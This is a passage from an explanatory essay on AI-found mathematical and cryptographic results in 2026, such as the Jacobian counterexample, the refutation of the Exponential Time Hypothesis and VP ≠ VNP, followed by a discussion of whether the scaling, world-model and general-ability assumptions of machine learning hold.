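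Computing the determinant takes more algebra, which Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* does with a short piece of code. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) also verifies the counterexample with Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a proof.

Blind search would almost certainly have failed. Terence Tao points out in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that every coefficient of the determinant except the constant one has to vanish. For a rule of this size, that is 1,329 coefficients, and the three polynomials have only 360 coefficients to choose, 120 each. The answer also doesn't seem to have been in the training data. A couple of days after the discovery, Cook (*Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, 2026) asked Claude what mathematicians used to believe about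 the conjecture, and Claude replied that it was still open and that nobody had found a counterexample.

Mathematicians soon worked out why the example exists. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any of them can serve as the linear polynomial, so three different pairs have the same product. Tao shows that the counterexample is essentially this multiplication in other coordinates. The conjecture is still open for rules with two numbers.

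### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

A 3-SAT problem has n unknowns, each either true or false, and a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to determine whether all the conditions can hold together. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps, which is more than 10³⁰ for 100 unknowns. Some methods need fewer steps, but in 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst cases, for some constant c above zero.

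Other researchers proved that if the hypothesis holds, many other tasks are hard too, such as finding a large group of people who all know one another. This work advanced steadily for 27 years, even though its central assumption was false. The theorems remain valid as if-then statements, but they no longer give any reason to think those tasks are hard.

OpenAI published the refutation on October 26, 2026. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the new running time in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a much smaller factor, it is at most

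2^(C × n × log log n / √(log n))

for some constant C. The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks toward zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for any c. It shrinks very slowly, though. With logarithms to base 2, the fraction is 1 when n is 65,536 and still 0.66 when n is 2¹⁰⁰.

Stefan Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the faster of OpenAI's two versions tries every combination unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ unknowns and conditions, a number more than 39,000 digits long. No computer could store such a problem. So although the result settles whether the hypothesis is true, it doesn't help with practical problems such as planning a company's timetable.

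OpenAI's proof came with a version in Lean, the proof checker that most of these projects use. Fortnow's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) says that Leonardo de Moura began Lean at Microsoft in 2013 to prove computer code correct. Szeider confirmed that the theorem in the Lean file is the intended one, with a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis. Within days, two computer scientists posted simpler proofs. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model had also found a proof on October 16, ten days before OpenAI published. The model used 14 million output tokens (words or parts of words) and had no human input.

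### VP ≠ VNP

For a two-by-two grid with a and b in the top row and c and d below, the *determinant* is ad − bc and the *permanent* is ad + bc. In a larger grid, each product takes one number from every row and every column. The determinant subtracts half of these products and adds the rest, while the permanent adds them all.

A 20-by-20 grid has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such products, but the determinant's minus signs allow shortcuts, so a computer can find it in several thousand steps. The best known methods for the permanent take about 2ⁿ steps for an n-by-n grid. People want a faster method because the permanent counts things. For example, if the rows are workers, the columns are jobs, and a 1 means that a worker can do a job, the permanent is the number of ways to give every worker a different job.

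In the late 1970s Leslie Valiant conjectured that no method using additions and multiplications can compute the permanent of an n × n matrix in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. This conjecture, written VP ≠ VNP, is the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find.

Anthropic and then OpenAI proved Valiant's conjecture on November 23, 2026. As Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude showed that the number of steps is at least

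2^(c × (log n)^(4/3))

for some constant c. A fixed power nᵏ is the same as 2^(k × log n), so the new bound overtakes it once c × (log n)^(1/3) exceeds k. With c set to 1, the bound equals n² for a grid of 256 rows, n³ for one of 134 million rows, and n¹⁰ for one of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rows. It is still far below 2ⁿ, so nobody knows how many steps the permanent really needs. But for more than forty years nobody had proved a bound that grows faster than n² log n, according to the Chinese outlet 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026).

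Claude's 70-page paper came with 73,000 lines of Lean code, and OpenAI's paper, published less than four hours later, came with about 440,000. Aaronson (2026) writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that this code certifies the proofs well beyond what a journal would normally demand.

Lean can't check whether the theorem it is given is the one people care about. This can be a serious problem when nobody reads the statements. The website Left to Solve invites the public to point AI agents at 45,232 open problems, and news reports credited it with 2,616 solutions. Number 10's *SP-03* (2026), a critical review, notes that many of the accepted proofs answered the wrong question. The danger is much smaller for a famous conjecture, because its statement is short and experts know exactly what it should say.

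### Thirty-two of the top hundred

Three results might be lucky exceptions, so it helps to start from a list of problems that no AI company compiled. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were solved in the six months before the count, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The earlier record was four in a year, so the recent annual rate is sixteen times as high.

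Most of the AI results were not counterexamples, which a computer can sometimes find by trying many possibilities. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. They also made up about a fifth (78 of 372) of a large batch of results that OpenAI released on October 6.

The count probably overstates how well AI would do on a typical problem. Ranking problems by mentions puts the famous ones first, and AI companies put the most effort into those.

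### The attack on HAWK

A digital signature lets the recipient of a message check who sent it. HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, was a candidate to become a US standard. Experts had examined it for two years without finding a serious weakness. In July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Finding the attack took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in model usage.

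Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each additional bit doubles an attacker's work. Halving the strength from 128 bits to 64 cuts the work from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴, a factor of about 18 billion billion.

HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026). Their withdrawal is strong confirmation that the attack works, since they had the most reason to look for a mistake in it. Nobody was using HAWK yet, so the attack did no damage, and it may have prevented some by coming before HAWK could become a standard that organizations relied on. By contrast, Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that he knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's October results, though he expected some to follow if people came to understand the ideas.

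### Failed attempts

A company can inflate a test score by announcing only its successes, but whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on how many attempts it took. Failures still matter for predicting whether a model will solve the next problem.

OpenAI disclosed how many problems it had tried for its October batch, as well as its results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports results on 372 of about 4,000 problems. OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63% of the 372, or about one in seventeen of all the problems it tried. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics. They estimate very roughly that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. If each failed attempt cost as much, the total cost per result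 was about eleven times higher, which is still cheap.

Reports of failure also go out of date quickly. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, Noam Brown of OpenAI said in August that the company had tried other major problems without success, apparently including some of the Millennium Prize problems. In September, OpenAI solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. In November, Alpöge and internal Claude models resolved another, the Riemann hypothesis.

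### Earlier human work

On October 26 OpenAI also released a proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Five outside experts accepted the proof. But Douglas, Gross and colleagues complained in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (November 2026) that OpenAI had not properly credited the human work the proof rests on.

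Other results depend on people's ideas too. Anthropic's 3-SAT paper cites 92 earlier works. A favorite technique of the mathematician Roman Sauer is to replace one kind of geometric object with another from a distant field. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he says he found it in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart".

The results are new, though the complaint about credit is fair. Human mathematicians also build on earlier papers, and Sauer repeats the common wisdom that each of them has only a few tricks. Nobody had combined these techniques before in a way that solved the problems. The complaint is stronger as a warning that AI might run out of material if people stopped inventing techniques. Current results can't settle whether that would happen, because people are still inventing them.

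### Proofs and understanding

These results show that AI can find proofs, counterexamples and attacks that experts had missed for years. Many mathematicians would say that finding them is not their main goal. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026), written before any of the results above, quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston's view that mathematics produces "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. *Mathematics in the Dark Forest* (Anderson, 2026) argues that understanding comes from hours of failed guesses, and that people can now skip them.

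A correct proof does not guarantee understanding. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a student checking every step of a difficult proof, yet having no intuition to offer when his adviser asked for it. But people can often extract the ideas afterward, as Tao did with the Jacobian counterexample. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that within days of an earlier AI result, related techniques had solved other important problems.

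Choosing questions is a separate skill, which open problems can't test because somebody has already chosen the question. Brown said in August that OpenAI's model was not creating new branches of mathematics or posing interesting conjectures. Models also judge research proposals poorly, which suggests the same limitation. The new results don't show how well AI would do in sciences where checking an idea takes months in a laboratory.

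It is also unclear whether AI can invent the new techniques that the hardest problems may require. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow argues that settling P versus NP needs techniques that AI won't come up with on its own, so an AI proof would be strong evidence against his view. In 2022 he thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of his informal proofs. He now says he has given up predicting what it will prove next.

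## Which assumptions of machine learning could still be wrong

Machine learning has no hard core in Lakatos's strict sense. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that researchers keep revising what they mean by intelligence as new systems appear, so no single idea of it holds the field together. But much of the field's work and funding depends on three assumptions:

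- More data, computing power and reinforcement learning will lead to general intelligence.
- Models succeed because they learn how the world works.
- Ability is close to a single quantity, so a model that improves on many tests will also improve at most other tasks.

Any one of them could be false while the others are true.

### Is scaling enough?

The best evidence for the first assumption is a regularity called a *scaling law*. A language model's *loss* measures how badly it predicts the next word. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and his colleagues at OpenAI found that loss falls with the computing power C used in training roughly as

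loss = A / C^0.05

where A is a constant. Ten times the computing power therefore cuts the loss by about 11%. Researchers have found similar laws over many orders of magnitude and use them to plan training runs. But loss is a proxy. The law doesn't specify which abilities a model will have at a given loss, or whether general intelligence is among them.

Richard Sutton, who helped invent reinforcement learning, considers language models a dead end, even though supporters of scaling often cite his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". The essay argues that methods that make use of more computing power eventually beat methods that rely on built-in human knowledge. Sutton thinks language models partly rely on such knowledge, since they learn from what people wrote. In Patel's September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he argued that a language model learns to predict what a person would say, not what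 will happen, and that it has no goal of its own, so it has no standard for judging its answers. He added that its weights stay fixed while people use it, so it learns nothing lasting from its mistakes.

Patel replied that training on text gives a model a good starting point. Reinforcement learning can only reward right answers if the model sometimes produces them, and a model trained on a wide range of text does. Sutton conceded that this could work in principle, but said that in practice researchers who start with human knowledge get locked into it. By 2026 he was a little more generous, and said in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that language models were about a quarter of intelligence.

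*强化学习之父* (金, 2026) reports that Sutton told a conference on July 17, 2026, that learning from human data could not generate new knowledge. Three days later, Levent Alpöge announced the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he had found with Claude. Sutton has a partial answer. He had told Patel that mathematics is different because a machine can work out the consequences of assumptions by computation, but must learn about the physical world from experience. Developers also now train the leading models partly by reinforcement learning, as he recommends. The mathematical results therefore count mainly against his view that a language model is the wrong place to start.

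Sutton's alternative, OaK, is an agent that sets its own sub-problems, learns a skill for solving each one, and learns what each skill leads to. In May he acknowledged that he had no large-scale examples to show (The Tech, *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13*, 2026). Neural networks that keep learning tend to forget old skills or lose the capacity to learn new ones, and nobody has reliably solved this problem. In July Sutton left the company Keen to work on it at his own firm, Oak Lab (Constantin, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, 2026). He thinks general intelligence may take another 5, 10 or even 20 years (胡, *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*, 2026).

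### Predictions that events have overtaken

Yann LeCun has also bet against language models, and The Tech reports that he has raised over a billion dollars for a laboratory that uses other methods. In January 2022 he thought no model, however large, could learn certain facts from text, such as that pushing a table also moves the objects on it. Language models were answering such questions correctly within about a year.

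In 2023 LeCun made a more general argument. Suppose each token a model produces has a probability p of taking the answer irreversibly off course. The chance that an answer of n tokens is still right is then

(1 − p)ⁿ

which shrinks quickly as n grows. Anthropic's model produced 14 million tokens in refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Even if p were one in a million, an unbroken chain of that length would succeed less than once in a million attempts. Models avoid this by checking their work and abandoning bad approaches, which the formula assumes they can't do. LeCun may still be right that another design would learn more efficiently, but this argument doesn't show it.

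In March 2022 the psychologist Gary Marcus published an essay called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". Two months later he listed five things that AI would not be able to do by 2029. One was to turn arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. AI now does this for long proofs of its own, and although "arbitrary" sets a higher standard, deep learning had not hit a wall in 2022. By 2025 Marcus was arguing that much of the recent progress came from combining neural networks with symbolic tools, such as programs that run code, which he had long recommended. This is partly fair, since people trust AI proofs largely because Lean, a symbolic program, checks them, but neural networks found the proofs.

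François Chollet has changed his mind more openly. In 2024 he said that OpenAI had set back progress toward general intelligence by five to ten years, because language models were drawing money and attention away from other ideas. That December OpenAI's o3 did well on his first ARC-AGI test, and he called it a real breakthrough. In 2025 he cut his forecast for general intelligence from about ten years to five. His criterion for general intelligence is that nobody can any longer devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI, and he does not regard a high ARC-AGI score as proof of it. Humanity's First Exam suggests that devising such tasks is getting difficult but is still possible, since even the five best models failed some easy questions when they had to be right every time.

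The first assumption has also changed. In 2020 it was mostly about training larger models on more text, and its supporters later added reinforcement learning and tools. A critic could call these additions repairs to the protective belt. Lakatos considered such repairs legitimate if they led to new successes, as these have.

If scaling turns out not to be enough, models will still have the abilities they have now, and proofs checked by Lean will still be valid. But forecasts that extend today's trend lines would fail, and so would investments that depend on them.

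### The orbit experiment

Supporters of the second assumption argue that predicting text well requires some knowledge of what the text describes. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) takes this view, treating language models as implicit *world models*, or internal models of how the world works. The best-known test of this idea used planets.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated 10 million solar systems using Newton's laws and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions on new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 would be exact.

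Such accuracy doesn't show that the model had learned Newton's law, since Kepler's ellipses give the same forecasts without using force. A model that had learned the law should be able to work out the other forces from a few measurements, so Vafa and colleagues tested whether this one could. They trained it further on the true forces at 1% of the positions in our solar system, and it predicted the forces at the other positions poorly.

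They then repeated the exercise with 10,000 simulated solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described the model's predictions. Newton's law says that the force is proportional to

m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The search never found this. It returned a different formula for each of five samples, and one of them, cos(cos(2.19m₁)), does not even include the distance. When Vafa and colleagues gave a very simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law all five times.

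The force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, but its orbit reveals almost nothing about that mass, because heavy and light planets fall toward the Sun in the same way. One objection is that this gave the simple method an unfair advantage. But Vafa and colleagues gave the transformer two force readings from every test system, and anyone applying Newton's law could have worked out the missing factor from just one of them.

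The same group also tested models trained on records of the board game Othello. When one model had to reconstruct the board, it often misplaced pieces, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the right one. The model seemed to represent about as much of the board as it needed to predict a legal move. This partial knowledge was still useful for telling which player had more pieces. After further training on that task, a transformer that had first learned from game records was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that had not.

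A small experiment tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are closer to the models people use. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and ten force readings, without being told that the readings were forces, and had to predict the remaining readings. Most of the answers were poor, although the pattern was easy to find. In the paper's printed example, multiplying a reading by the square of the planet's distance from the Sun always gives about 0.0212. The models could all have stated Newton's law if asked, but they did not recognize that it applied. The experiment covered only five solar systems and used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about the models of December 2026.

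### Kepler's model or Newton's

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to how the orbit model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word. At the start of training, the model represented neighboring bins as no more similar than distant ones. The model never fully learned which bins were close together, and without accurate distances it could not compute a force that depends on distance.

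Liu and colleagues trained new models on plain coordinates, with some noise added to make them more robust. They also varied how many past positions a model could see. Then they checked how well they could read two things from its internal activity, the gravitational force and the shape of the ellipse:

| Positions visible | Force (R²) | Shape of ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
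| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

A model that saw only two positions worked like Newton, and one that saw a hundred worked like Kepler. The reason is fairly simple. Over a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

A model given two positions is missing only the acceleration, so it can hardly predict well without computing it. If it is given a hundred positions, it can fit an ellipse and continue the curve. The ellipse-fitting model made better long-range predictions because noise in any one position affected it less. A researcher who compared the two models only on their predictions would have chosen the one that represented the force less well.

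This reply shows that transformers can represent Newton's force, but it doesn't overturn the original result. Liu and colleagues used a simpler problem, with one planet and no varying masses, and didn't test whether their model would apply the force to a new task.

More data of the same kind may not help. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (Yuan and Liu, 2026) compares gravity with a spring-like force that grows with distance. With suitable units, both produce the same circular orbit at a distance of 1, so even a perfect recording of that orbit is not enough to identify the force. Releasing the object from rest at a distance of 2 is enough, because the spring-like force then pulls it inward eight times as hard as gravity does. An experiment can therefore settle a question that any number of forecasts would leave open. This ambiguity does not explain the orbit model's failure,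 however, because its training data included ellipses of many sizes.

### Must a capable agent model its world?

*General agents contain world models* (2025) gives a mathematical argument for the second assumption. It proves that any agent good enough at a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned to predict its environment. Roughly, an observer offers the agent a choice between two bets, such as that an action will work at most 30 times in 100 or that it will work more often. By varying the number and watching where the agent switches, the observer can work out the probability of success that the agent acts on. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the proof to agents that see only part of their surroundings.

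The theorem is consistent with the orbit experiment. It requires an agent to predict what will happen next, which the orbit model did very well, but not to learn a compact law that also applies to other problems. It is also unclear whether current language models achieve enough goals reliably enough to meet the theorem's conditions.

Systems built around a world model have the same problem. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) tested three of them on simple tasks, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart. One came from the family of designs LeCun favors, which predict an abstract summary of the next scene instead of its pixels. None of the three modeled the motion faithfully. When they worked from images, their predictions for the cart and pole went wrong within 0.6 seconds of simulated time, mainly because they estimated speeds poorly. Two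 still earned high rewards. The models were small, so the result doesn't rule out LeCun's approach, but it gives no reason yet to prefer it.

If the second assumption is false, models will keep the abilities they have shown, just as Ptolemy's tables still gave useful forecasts after astronomers rejected the model behind them. But people would have less reason to trust a model in conditions unlike its training. Engineers would have to test it again for each new use, because success in one setting would be weak evidence of success in the next.

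### One ability or many?

The main evidence for the third assumption is that when researchers pool many models, one factor explains most of the differences between their scores. But such a factor can appear without a single underlying ability, as the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed for human intelligence more than a century ago. Suppose there are 1,000 small, unrelated abilities and each test draws on a random half of them. Any two tests then share about 250 of their 500 abilities, so their scores have a correlation of about 0.5. A statistician would find a strong general factor even though no general ability exists.

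*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) argues that evaluators should give up the idea of an underlying intelligence and measure how broadly and reliably a model performs. The paper notes that ARC-AGI, a puzzle test, ranks models differently from LMArena, a site where people vote for the answer they prefer. This is weak evidence, because voters also respond to tone and length, so one would expect the rankings to differ anyway.

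Their alternative also relies partly on the idea they reject, because a single scale of difficulty is almost as strong an assumption as a single scale of ability. They arrange tasks by difficulty and favor models that succeed on every task up to some level and fail above it. This makes sense only if the same tasks are hard for every model. Yet Nguyen describes AI's abilities as jagged, with models that can solve research-level mathematics and still get trivial arithmetic wrong.

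If ability is not a single quantity, every score would still be accurate for the tasks it covers, but the Epoch Capabilities Index would be a poor guide to any particular job. Buyers would need to test models on their own work. Epoch's test of models on its own staff's tasks already suggests this.

### The alchemy dispute

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, then at Google, accepted an award at a leading machine learning conference for a paper he had written with Benjamin Recht ten years earlier. In his speech, he said that machine learning had become alchemy. He acknowledged that alchemists had made useful things, but he didn't want health care and public debate to depend on methods that nobody understood.

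One of Rahimi's examples was batch normalization, a technique that rescales the signals inside a network and makes it easier to train. Its inventors thought it worked by stopping the signals from drifting during training, but Rahimi complained that nobody had shown this. The following year, Shibani Santurkar and her colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used random noise to put the drift back, and the networks still trained about equally well. The usual explanation was therefore wrong, even though the technique was a real advance.

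LeCun called the comparison with alchemy insulting and wrong. He replied that engineering has often come before theory, as the steam engine came before thermodynamics. He also warned that researchers had neglected neural networks for more than a decade partly because there was no good theory of them.

LeCun's history is right, and it answers the charge that a field without a theory cannot make progress. Anyone could see how much water a steam engine pumped for each ton of coal, whatever they believed about heat. But thermodynamics later gave engineers something they could not easily have found by building more engines, which was a limit. An engine that takes in heat at temperature T₁ and gives it off at T₂, both measured from absolute zero, can turn at most

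1 − T₂/T₁

of that heat into work. With steam at 450 kelvin and cooling water at 300, that is a third. Machine learning has no comparable formula for how capable a given method can become, so nobody can calculate whether it will reach general intelligence.

Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, partly accepts the charge that machine learning is alchemy. He notes that medicine also uses treatments that nobody fully understands, yet people don't call it alchemy. He thinks the difference is that a biologist can usually tell whether to look for an explanation in molecules, cells or organs. When a network behaves oddly, the cause might be a few neurons, the training method, the data or all of these. Developers therefore rely on testing instead of understanding. He thinks this may be enough to make models more capable, but not to make them safe, because safety also depends on how they behave in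 conditions that nobody has tested.

### Could AI entrench a wrong theory?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raised a different worry in their 2025 essay "Could AI Slow Science?". If AI makes it easy to extend a theory until it fits the data, scientists may keep a wrong theory for longer. They compare this with adding epicycles to the Earth-centered system. The story that astronomers kept adding epicycles is a legend, but the worry doesn't depend on it, because a neural network is far more adaptable than any set of circles.

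The orbit models show how this could happen. A scientist whose model predicts positions almost perfectly has little practical reason to look for the law behind them. Among the orbit models, the one that represented the force best also gave worse long-range forecasts.

In January 2026, Qianyue Hao and colleagues reported in *Nature* on about 41 million research papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, but their work as a whole covered a nearly 5% narrower range of topics. A narrower range could make it harder for rival theories to get started. However, the study did not measure whether any theory was wrong, and most of the papers predate today's language models.

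In mathematics, by contrast, AI has refuted the Jacobian conjecture and the Exponential Time Hypothesis, on which researchers had built for decades. But a single proof or counterexample can overturn such statements, and nobody can save them by adjusting a parameter. Theories in biology or economics are easier to patch, so these results are only weak evidence that AI would correct mistakes there too.

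The risk of keeping a wrong theory probably depends on how scientists use AI. A model fitted to existing data will tend to preserve the assumptions used to collect that data. An AI system that searches for experiments where rival theories predict different results, such as releasing an object from rest to distinguish gravity from a spring, could expose a wrong theory sooner.
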